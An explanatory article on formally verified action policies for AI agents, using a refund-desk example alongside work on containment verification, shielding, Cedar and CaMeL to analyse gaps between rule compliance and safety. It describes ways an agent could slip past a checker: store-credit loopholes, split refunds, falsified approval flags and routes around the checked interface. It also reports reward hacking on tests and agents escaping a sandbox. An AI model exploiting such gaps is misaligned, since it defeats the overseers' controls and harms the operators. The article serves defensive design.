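# How capable AI agents can exploit gaps in formally verified action policies

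## How a formally checked action policy works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as calling a software tool, making a payment or sending a message. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. An action policy is a set of written rules about which actions an agent may take, and when. To enforce the rules, developers put a checker between the agent and its tools. This program compares each proposed action with the policy, then allows or blocks it. An action policy is verified when someone has proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that the checker enforces it.

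A formally checked action policy is appealing because nobody has to trust the agent. An LLM's choices are hard to predict, and an attacker can sometimes redirect the model with instructions hidden in an email or a web page. The checker is conventional software, and a good one is small enough to verify formally. But the proof applies only to the rules as written and the world as described. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find one that breaks no rule and still does harm. The range of harmful actions left open to it depends on exactly what the proof establishes.

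### The refund desk

For example, an online shop might put an agent in charge of refunds under a policy with one rule: the agent needs a supervisor's approval before refunding more than $100 in a single request. A request is one call by the agent to the refund tool, for one order and one amount. The agent can also ask a supervisor for approval and write to customers.

To apply the rule, the checker needs the state, which consists of the approvals the supervisors have entered and the refunds that have already gone out. The agent's actions change the state, and the whole sequence of actions and resulting states in one run is called a trace.

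Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived broken, and the agent proposes a $64 refund on that order. The checker finds that $64 is within the $100 limit and passes the call to the payment service, which sends the money. The state now contains one more refund.

A customer then complains about a $240 coffee machine, and the agent proposes a $240 refund. This is over the limit, so the checker looks in the state for an approval that matches the order and the amount, finds none and blocks the call. The agent can ask a supervisor to approve the refund, and if the supervisor does, the same call goes through on the second attempt.

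Neither decision depended on whether the goods were really faulty. The checker uses only the amount and the list of approvals, so the agent's reasons have no effect, whether they are sound, mistaken or invented. This makes it hard for an agent to argue its way past the checker, because no argument changes the result of comparing 240 with 100. It also means the rule covers very little of what the shop cares about.

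### What a proof adds to testing

The shop could test its checker with refunds of $64, $100, $101 and $240, each with and without approval. If all the answers are correct, the shop knows that the checker handles those cases. The checker could still be wrong in a case that nobody tried, such as a refund whose approval belongs to a different order.

A proof covers every case at once by reasoning about an unspecified amount, x. Suppose the checker has allowed a refund of x dollars. The checker's code has only two branches that lead to a payment. One runs only when x is at most 100, and the other only when the state holds a matching approval. So the refund obeys the rule, whatever x is and whatever happened earlier in the trace. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that automated reasoning can establish that a requirement holds across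 a system without testing every possible path.

The same mathematics can expose mistakes in the policy that a careful reader would miss. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example. A rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An author then edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The edit loosens the rule, though the added condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, which the old rule denied. An analysis tool that turns both versions into formulas reports that the new one is more permissive.

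Proofs about a checker usually establish a safety property, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes intuitively as "something bad should never happen". The paper's exact definition is that if a trace breaks the property, some finite opening stretch of it already does, and no continuation can repair the breach. At the refund desk, the bad thing is a payment over $100 without approval. Such a payment happens at a particular step, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change the fact that it happened. A checker can enforce a safety property because it only has to stop the step that would complete the breach.

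Many reasonable demands are liveness properties, such as "Every customer with a broken kettle eventually gets the money back." This is not a safety property because no length of wait violates it, since the refund might still come tomorrow. A checker that blocks every refund satisfies the refund desk's safety property but violates this liveness property.

Safety properties can cover several steps, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The checker can apply such a rule only if the state records what the rule refers to. The refund rule refers only to the present amount and the approvals on file.

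### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a general form of this kind of guarantee for LLM agents. Their theorem is about the agentic framework, which is the software that runs an LLM in a loop, reads its output and carries out the actions it selects. The framework does the checker's job, and they call it the containment layer. They compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever has gone wrong in the control room.

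Moon and Varshney begin by assuming nothing about the AI. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about programs. A Dafny programmer can declare a procedure without writing its body. The verifier then has only the type of the procedure's return value to work with, so a proof must hold for every value of that type. This treatment is usually called "havoc". They declare the AI as such a procedure, one that returns an action. At the refund desk, the agent might ask at any step to refund any amount on any order. A proof that allows for all these requests covers a helpful agent, a malfunctioning one and one that is plotting against the shop, because it doesn't depend on which of them is choosing.

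They describe the framework as a labelled transition system. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of boundary events, an initial state, and a relation that gives the possible steps. A boundary event is whatever crosses from the system to the outside, such as a payment of $64. When the framework rejects an action, the step still has an event, but it is one with no effect. The policy is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of each step:

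> Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action the AI issued, e is the boundary event, and s′ is the state afterwards. For the refund rule, Π is true of a step unless e is a payment of more than $100 for which s contains no matching approval. Because Π depends on the event as well as the action and the states, it constrains what the framework sends out, and a system could not satisfy it just by keeping its log in order.

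The framework's real operation is messier than one would like for a proof, so Moon and Varshney use two transition systems. An abstract model sets out safe behaviour in a simple form, and a concrete model follows the framework's operation. What ties them together is a relation called refinement, which has three conditions:

- The two initial states correspond.
- Whenever the concrete model takes a step from a state that corresponds to an abstract one, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, and the new states and the two events correspond again.
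- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

The theorem assumes that the abstract model satisfies its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and that the concrete model refines the abstract one. It follows that every step of every concrete trace satisfies the concrete policy, regardless of what chooses the actions.

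The proof is a short induction. For any trace that any agent produces, the initial real and abstract states correspond. Refinement guarantees that the agent's first action has an abstract step with the same action that ends in a corresponding state. The same holds for each later action, so there is an abstract trace with exactly the same actions as the real one. That abstract trace is safe because the first premise covers all action sequences. The third condition of refinement then implies, step by step, that the real trace is safe too. The proof does not depend on how the agent picks its actions.

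If the refund desk had such a proof, an agent could make a million refund calls in an order no tester had imagined, and each call would still lead either to a payment that obeys the rule or to no payment.

Moon and Varshney completed the proof for PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a fixed number of steps. They tested two agent designs, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents, in four runs altogether. Dafny accepted every proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. They then compiled the verified code to Python and fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. To their knowledge, this is the first deductive verification of an agentic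 framework. It covers only four kinds of action, and they say nobody has yet shown that the method scales to interfaces with dozens.

### What the theorem rests on

Every such proof has a trusted base, the parts of the system that it assumes to be correct and does not check. The one Moon and Varshney list contains the policy Π, the definitions that link the abstract model to the concrete one, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a thin layer of code that turns the LLM's raw output into a typed action. It also contains an assumption about the world outside the program, which they call effect exclusivity. The LLM and its training are not part of the trusted base.

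The theorem cannot test whether the policy itself is right. If a clerk at the shop types 1000 where the manager said 100, Dafny will still prove that the checker enforces a limit of $1,000. Moon and Varshney found a less obvious case in their own experiment, in which LLMs wrote the formal specifications, starting from a template with a field for the agent's tool calls. The template did not fit the document-retrieving agent, because that agent's important action was to read a document and the template had no field for that. In the runs where the LLM could see the agent's code, it dealt with the mismatch by leaving the tool-call field permanently empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true, because there were no recorded tool calls. The proof succeeded, and the specification also passed three quality gates, two of which Moon and Varshney had designed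 to reject specifications that demand nothing or that cannot tell a sound model from a faulty one.

The LLM did better when it could not see the code. It used the tool-call field to represent document reads, so the rule applied to them. In the case that failed, every line of the proof was correct, and a reader who saw only the verifier's verdict would have had no reason to worry. Moon and Varshney conclude that the gates are necessary but not sufficient, and propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can actually occur.

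Effect exclusivity is the assumption that every outside effect of the agent passes through the checked interface. The assumption would fail for the refund desk if the agent also had a web browser logged in to the payment provider. The theorem would still hold for every refund call, but the agent could send money through the browser. Moon and Varshney name many ways around the interface, including direct calls to Python functions, unrestricted access to files or the network, flaws in the operating system's kernel and hardware faults. Their remedy is to run the whole process in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access. They note that engineers audit sandboxes but do not normally prove them correct.

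The theorem applies to the concrete model of the framework, which leaves out timing, concurrency (several things happening at once) and side channels. No formal proof connects the model to the deployed Python in these respects. Verified software has failed in practice at similar gaps between model and program. At the refund desk, for example, one would want to check whether two calls that arrive together could both use the same approval.

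The guarantee also depends on how finely the interface divides up actions. An action such as "refund x dollars on order o" gives the policy an amount to compare with a limit. If the agent's only action is "run this command on the server", the policy can do little more than allow or forbid running commands. Moon and Varshney write that an interface that exposes a general-purpose command line reduces the guarantee to one about that command line.

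Dafny reports a failed refinement proof before anyone deploys the system, but it gives no warning when a real effect bypasses the interface (a model gap) or when Π misses something it was intended to express (a requirement gap).

Π can refer only to typed actions and their arguments, boundary events and state, so it cannot express truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation, which Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude. The checker handles a message to a customer as a recipient and a piece of text. The refund agent could therefore falsely tell the owner of the coffee machine that the shop never refunds more than $100 and still satisfy Π at every step. Moon and Varshney present their method as a fail-safe for one class of harms, to be used alongside work on the model itself. They also claim that its guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is plainly true of the theorem,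 since a stronger agent is still only a source of actions, but the theorem does not show whether its assumptions hold equally well for a stronger agent.

### Shielding

The refund rule is easy to enforce in one respect, because the bad event is a single payment that has to go through the checker. Often, though, the action that causes harm comes well before the harm itself. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a checker that intervenes only when the car leaves the road is too late. To block the right action, the checker has to predict what will happen next.

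Alshiekh and colleagues developed such a checker for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They call it a shield, and they took both the name and the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety in reactive systems. They build the shield from a safety property and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse description of how the world can respond to each action.

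The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds each time it is opened or closed. The agent's aim is to save energy, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The shield leaves that learning to the agent but blocks it from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, so with nothing flowing out, a tank at 94 litres would reach the limit before the valve could close.

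Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by setting up a game between the system and its environment. On each turn, the environment produces an observation and the system responds with an action. The system wins if play never enters an unsafe state. An algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep play in this region. For the water tank, the game has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the property and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could make it lead to a violation.

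A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check each action the agent chooses and replace unsafe ones with safe ones. In the second arrangement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield keeps correcting them, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

By design, the guarantee holds only in environments that match the abstraction. When the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts it as a win for the system because, as Alshiekh and colleagues explain, the system needs to work correctly only where the environment conforms. If the pipe to the tank delivers 3 litres a second instead of the assumed 2, the shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. Three seconds later, with no outflow, 102 litres have gone into a tank that holds 100. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about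 the flow rate is false. In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states in which the abstraction has failed into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. No action can lose from there, so there is no basis for the shield to block any, and its protection ends.

Containment verification avoids much of this burden because its policies refer to events that the framework itself emits, so it does not need to predict how the world will respond. It can therefore enforce only rules about those events. Enforcing a rule such as "never send a refund that will later turn out to be fraudulent" would require a model of customers, and the enforcement would be only as reliable as that model.

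Shields have become easier to use since 2017, though building the model is still the hard part. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield-building program, Tempest, to the standard software for training reinforcement-learning agents. Tempest handles environments with random outcomes. For each action in each state, it computes a risk, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The user sets a threshold, say 0.05, and the shield permits the actions whose risk does not exceed it. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so an agent that repeatedly takes actions at or near the threshold can have a total risk above it over a whole trace.

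Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe, a collection of environments in which the program generates the shield's model from the environment's own definition. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents reached high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The model matches the environment by construction in these tests, so the results don't show how a shield performs when the two differ. In other settings, Pranger and Könighofer write, constructing a faithful model "remains a formidable challenge". Their present tools also have to list every state explicitly, which limits them to small environments.

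### Checkers on AI agents in 2026

LLM agents act in an open world whose states nobody can list in full, and the checkers that developers attach to them mostly compare a proposed tool call with rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for such rules in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent makes a financial transaction above a threshold amount, the system asks the user to confirm. They implemented the language for agents that execute code, embodied agents and autonomous driving. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, classes AgentSpec with the peer-reviewed tools whose results no independent group has replicated.

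AgentSpec enforces rules at run time, and *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof beforehand. The system takes a description of the agent and a security request, both in ordinary language, and generates a policy function and the formal conditions it should meet. A verifier then proves that the code meets them. At run time, the function intercepts the agent's actions, and if it finds a violation it can block the action, end the task or start a dialogue with the agent about a new plan. The proof shifts the trusted base but doesn't shrink it, because the conditions are also translated from ordinary language.

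CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the narrower aim of stopping prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. In the design that *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) describes, one LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan for it in restricted Python. Another LLM reads the untrusted material and has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with where it came from, and applies policies before every tool call. A planted instruction can change a value, such as the address in an email, but it cannot add a step to the plan, and the labels let the policy stop a value from an untrusted source from reaching the wrong tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with comparable task performance. Researchers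 are still developing CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic so that some checks can take place before the plan runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) examines injections that pass from one agent to another.

The approach that has gone furthest into commercial use is Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. A Cedar policy, as *AutoCedar* (2026) sets out, is a finite set of "permit" and "forbid" rules. Each rule says who may or may not do what to which resource, with optional conditions. The refund rule might look like this:

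```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 100 || context.approved };
```

Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a "forbid" overrides a "permit", so this one rule is enough to block the $240 refund. Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, describes the program that evaluates the rules as formally verified, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) mentions a verification effort that pairs the proof language Lean with the programming language Rust. That proof covers how Cedar reaches a decision from the facts it receives, not whether those facts are true, so the protection the rule above gives depends on where "approved" comes from. AWS points out that some data, such as a customer's status, reaches Cedar in a login token that the LLM cannot alter, while other data comes from the LLM's own tool call. If the shop let the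 agent fill in "approved" as part of the call, the agent could get past the limit by supplying a false value, even though the checker enforced the rule correctly.

AWS made a Cedar-based checker for agents generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It sits in a gateway between agents and their tools and evaluates each request before allowing access. AWS states that enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so the customer has to ensure effect exclusivity by making sure there is no route around it. In December AWS also had a service called Greenlight in preview, which uses an LLM to draft rules from a company's documents and automated reasoning to find conflicts among them. Pogorelec reports that Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics plan to use it.

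Having an LLM draft the rules saves a great deal of labour. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates agents' written instructions into Cedar, using automated critics to send back poor drafts. Automated analysis can detect that a rule permits everything or contradicts another rule, but not whether the manager meant $100 or $1,000. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the bottleneck of the whole field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the original. Cedar is a different and simpler language, so the figure may not carry over, but later proofs would not catch a translation that is valid but has the wrong meaning.

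Cedar also leaves out loops and stateful operations. This keeps decisions fast and makes policies easier to analyze mathematically, but each decision concerns only a single call. A weekly cap on the refunds an agent pays out works only if another program keeps the running total and supplies it with the call. NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. Raman (2026) gives three reasons in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*: a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare, the language is an open standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order and history of actions. Temporal policies were still planned as of November 2026. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on LLM agents, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

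## What counts as a gap between compliance and safety

At the refund desk, the dangerous runs are the ones that the checker allows and the shop would regret. Together they form a set of traces:

> G = { t : the checker accepts every step of t, and the people responsible would reject t as harmful }

The people responsible are those with authority to judge the agent's actions and change its rules, such as the shop's managers. A trace belongs to G if they would reject it once they knew the facts, even if they never look at it.

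G contains whole traces because some harm comes from a total or from the order of events, and doesn't show in any single step. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines a related gap decision by decision, as every pair of a state and an action on which the written policy disagrees with the policy the organization needs. This also covers rules that are too strict. In the paper's example, an airline's rule offers $50 to a passenger whose flight is delayed and who asks to change the booking, though the airline meant to compensate anyone the delay affected. An agent that follows the rule literally will refuse to compensate a passenger who only reports the delay. G instead concerns rules that permit too much. A checker that blocked every action would leave G almost empty, so a small G is useful only if the agent can still do its job.

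### Intent, rules, model and world

A harmful trace can get past a checker for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a framework for sorting them. They wrote it for AI agents that produce software. Such an agent keeps revising a program P until an evaluator E, which might be a set of tests or a formal proof, accepts it as meeting the requirements R under a model M of the environment:

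> E(P, R, M) = pass

The framework also applies to action policies if we substitute the agent's trace for the program and the checker for the evaluator.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| I, intent | What the people responsible want | Settle genuine complaints, and give away no large sums unsupervised |
| R, requirements | The written rules, which approximate I | No refund above $100 in a single request without approval |
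| W, world | Everything that affects the outcome | The customers, the goods and the money that moves |
| M, model | The part of W that the proof and the checker describe | The amounts requested, and the approvals and refunds on file |
| P | What the evaluator judges | The agent's trace |
| E, evaluator | The procedure that accepts or rejects P | The checker |

"Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model. Intent has no authoritative written form. Once a manager writes part of it down, that text belongs to R and may be incomplete or wrong.

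Every run has two descriptions. One is the record in M, which consists of the requests, amounts and approvals that the checker can read. The other is what happened in W. If a trace has passed the checker and the people responsible reject it, at least one of three things is true:

- The record breaks R, and the checker accepted it anyway. This is an evaluation gap.
- The record obeys R, but what really happened breaks it. This is a model gap.
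- What really happened obeys R as well, and the people responsible still reject it. This is a requirement gap.

### The three gaps at the refund desk

An evaluation gap is an error in the checker. Suppose a programmer stores the refund amount in eight bits, which hold numbers from 0 to 255. Larger numbers wrap around to zero, so a request for $300 becomes $44, and the checker allows it without approval. The shop's tests would have missed this error because the largest amount they used was $240, which fits in eight bits.

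As an example of a model gap, suppose a customer in London returns a toaster that cost £95, and the agent requests a refund of 95. The checker reads the number as dollars and allows it. The payment service then sends £95, which is worth more than $100, so the payment breaks the rule even though the record is in order. The same confusion can also make the checker too strict. It would block a refund of ¥9,000, which is worth well under $100.

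A requirement gap opens if the shop gives the agent a second tool, for issuing store credit, without revising the rule. The owner of the $240 coffee machine can now receive $240 in credit without approval. The checker works correctly, since store credit isn't a refund, and its record is accurate. The managers would still object, because the customer can walk out with $240 worth of goods.

The words "in a single request" create another requirement gap. The managers care about how much money leaves the shop without supervision, but the rule limits each payment separately, so it allows three refunds of $80 but not one of $240. Any rule about single steps has this gap when the intent concerns the total.

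Krentsel and colleagues trace requirement gaps to omission, ambiguity, conflict between rules, and change in what people want. A formal rule has only one meaning, so whoever translates an ambiguous sentence into code has to pick a reading. If they pick the wrong one, the gap remains but is harder to see because the code is no longer ambiguous.

One failure can involve more than one gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. There was a requirement gap because no requirement stated that the store must keep whatever its users supply. There was also a model gap because the test values were predictable, unlike real ones. Closing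 both gaps would have taken two separate changes, adding the missing requirement and using more realistic test data.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap by showing that, of the traces M allows, the checker accepts only those that obey R. The eight-bit error would make such a proof fail. But the proof takes R and M as given. It can't close the other two gaps, which are differences between R and I and between M and W, because neither I nor W appears in it. The containment theorem of Moon and Varshney has the same limits. Even the evaluation gap closes only for the checker that the verifier examined. If the deployed program behaves differently, Krentsel and colleagues count the difference as a model gap.

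A proof can also do damage by making people more confident in a bad rule. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof over misstated requirements "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". Choi and colleagues similarly complain that the systems that enforce policies on agents, including VeriGuard, all assume the policy is complete and correct.

### Exploits, breaches, mistakes and welcome surprises

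A loophole is a requirement gap that someone uses to reach a result the rules were meant to prevent. Several other things resemble using a gap, and the differences affect what a checker can do about them.

A gap between compliance and safety is different from a broken rule. Choi and colleagues distinguish runs that violate the written policy from runs that follow it and are still wrong, and they note that most work on self-improving agents has dealt with violations. A correct checker stops actions that violate the written policy, provided the actions go through it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a breach, not compliance, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. However, Krentsel and colleagues also trace it to gaps in the task's rules and in the assumed isolation.

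Innocent mistakes are harder to separate from exploits, because traces in G can come from either. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied such mistakes in a simulated workplace. In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staffing document restricted to HR and management, but neither its name nor anything else the agent can see reveals this. Nobody is attacking the system, and the agent does what a well-meaning user asked. Each of the five models tested broke policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. If the checker lacks the hidden facts too, this is a model gap. Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to those facts. Under test conditions they describe as favourable, it judged actions correctly 93.0% of the time, against 68.8% for one that examined only the content.

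Whether behaviour counts as an exploit depends on why it was chosen. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measured objective through behaviour the designers did not want, and Krentsel and colleagues apply the term only where a gap in R or M helped that behaviour get selected. Their example is a race, a fault in which two operations interfere because of their timing. A race that escapes the tests is an ordinary bug, but it is reward hacking if an agent removes the locks that prevented it because the program then runs faster and the tests don't include the workload that would expose the problem. The agent need not intend to deceive, as long as a search over many options favoured this one because of the gap.

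Suppose the shop scores its refund agent on how quickly it closes complaints. The agent might issue $240 in store credit because waiting for a supervisor would lower its score, or because the customer asked for credit and the agent saw no problem with it. Only the first is an exploit, but both could produce the same trace, and a checker that checks only traces can't distinguish them. This is one reason to define G by the outcome rather than by the agent's motives.

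Some unforeseen actions are beneficial. The refund agent might notice that the manufacturer replaces broken kettles for free and write to tell the customer how to claim. The managers would be delighted, although no rule mentions this, just as no rule mentions store credit. The two cases differ in I but not in R, so somebody has to judge them.

People don't always judge consistently, either. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policies in a benchmark of simulated customer service. The airline in the benchmark forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and it lets passengers in other cabins change flights. The policy doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a ticket first and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised its tasks, they allowed this in one task and refused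 it in another. They put the difference in the instructions for each task and left the policy clause unchanged. The boundary of G is therefore unclear wherever the people responsible disagree or haven't decided.

### Why nobody can certify the outer gaps closed

Once the managers discover the store-credit gap, they can add store credit to the rule. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that, for systems in an open and changing world, it is generally impossible to certify that no gap is left, however many such repairs are made. They argue this for both the requirement gap and the model gap. The argument has older roots in artificial intelligence and economics.

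John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called one version of this difficulty the qualification problem. A rule such as "a rowboat can be used to cross a river" holds only if the boat has rowlocks and unbroken oars that fit them. However many conditions one adds, somebody can think of another. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy (1980) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A difficult listener proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. After the puzzler rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

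The bridge resembles a requirement gap, since the stated rules permit a solution that the puzzler didn't want. The leak resembles a model gap, since the intended solution depends on an unstated fact about the boat. McCarthy thinks the only sure way to exclude all such replies might be to write out the formal version of the puzzle, in which a state is just the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. People instead assume that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions and what common sense supplies. That assumption is part of solving a puzzle, but McCarthy says that at a real river it is only "a rule of conjecture", which one must give up after learning that the boat leaks. A proof about an agent likewise assumes that M includes everything relevant, but the agent acts in the real world, where that assumption can be false.

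Economists met the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, says that actual contracts "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". In his example, a power plant moves in next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, so purity is hard to specify in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it.

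Hart's central question is who decides what the contract leaves out. Ownership is one answer, since a power plant that buys the mine can order low-ash coal. An action policy also settles this, often without anyone noticing. The agent decides about store credit if the checker allows whatever no rule forbids, but the shop decides if the checker blocks whatever no rule permits, as Cedar does. Even then, the agent chooses how often and for whom to use the actions it is allowed.

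*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI agent's behaviour during training. It matches the reasons why contracts are incomplete with reasons why rewards are faulty. Contract drafters and reward designers can't think of every case, and they may decide that covering more cases isn't worth the effort. Drafters can't make a contract depend on facts that no court could verify, just as designers can't make a reward depend on something that nobody knows how to make a machine learn. Both may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

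Incomplete contracts between people mostly work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example about moving boxes. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid per box will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. Someone who broke the vase would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Similarly, a human clerk told "no refunds above $100 without approval" would probably understand that handing out $240 in credit defeats the point.

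This contrast is less sharp than it was in 2018, because LLMs are trained on a lot of text about vases and shops. Krentsel and colleagues grant that agents have broad knowledge but argue that nobody can count on them to apply it whenever the rules leave something out. Whatever the agent knows, the checker enforces R as written, with no implied terms.

The argument about certification itself takes the two gaps in turn. To certify the requirement gap closed, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the people responsible would accept, in every relevant situation. They might try to record a verdict on every possible trace. Krentsel and colleagues see three obstacles:

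- Much intent is tacit, because people can judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the rule they are applying.
- People discover what they want by watching what happens. A manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after the agent has processed its first four-figure one.
- Judging every trace would require a description of every condition that could affect the verdict, which amounts to a model with nothing missing.

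Two programs built instead to predict the verdicts could agree on every past case and differ on the next unfamiliar one. Past verdicts wouldn't be enough to tell which program was right.

Reasoning within M cannot rule out a model gap, because whether M omits something important depends on what lies outside M. Adding detail produces a larger model with the same problem. Real-world trials help, but some conditions, such as a large outage, are too expensive or dangerous to test, and the world may change after the trials. The agent can itself cause such a change. For example, if people learn that refunds up to $100 go through unquestioned, the shop may start to receive many claims for $99.

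Economists have challenged part of the reasoning about contracts. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points out that people may foresee a case even if they can't describe it in advance. Suppose a firm hires a research unit to invent something that neither can yet describe. The contract can require the researchers to present their invention and let the firm either buy it at a price fixed beforehand or refuse it and pay nothing. If the two sides can't renegotiate, this works as well as a contract that described the invention. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue more generally that the parties need only be able to assign probabilities to what they might gain or lose. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, adds that such parties may still do worse than they would with a fully contingent contract.

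These results suggest that a right to refuse can replace much of the work of describing cases in advance. A supervisor who can reject a proposed refund before the money leaves doesn't need to have foreseen the case. But someone must look at each proposal and recognize a bad one, while the appeal of an automatic checker is that it decides most cases without a person. The economists' results therefore don't support the hope that a written rule can be certified as complete.

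A gap that nobody can certify as closed might still be closed, or might contain nothing the agent will ever reach. Krentsel and colleagues also set a higher standard than safety requires. They require R to permit exactly what people accept, but G is empty whenever everything the checker permits is acceptable, even if the checker also blocks many acceptable actions.

### Narrow properties

Krentsel and colleagues accept that both gaps can be certified closed when the intent and the relevant world have explicit bounds. Their example is an eight-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. If the intent is only that it output (x + y) mod 256, meaning that totals wrap around after 255, then R can express that intent exactly. M can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the circuit's fixed logic. The certificate covers only this property. Covering the circuit's speed, power consumption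 or heat tolerance would require additions to R and M, which could have gaps of their own.

When a program checks a mathematical proof in a formal system, there is practically no model gap, because that system is the whole of the relevant world. A requirement gap can remain if someone has translated an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement.

An action policy can contain properties nearly as narrow, such as "The refund tool never sends more than 100 units of the order's currency without a matching approval." This leaves little room for dispute, and anyone who wanted only that could reasonably call the requirement gap closed. But the shop's managers want to avoid large unsupervised losses, and the property doesn't cover losses from store credit or repeated small refunds. Broadening it to cover them brings back the hard questions, such as what counts as a loss and over what period.

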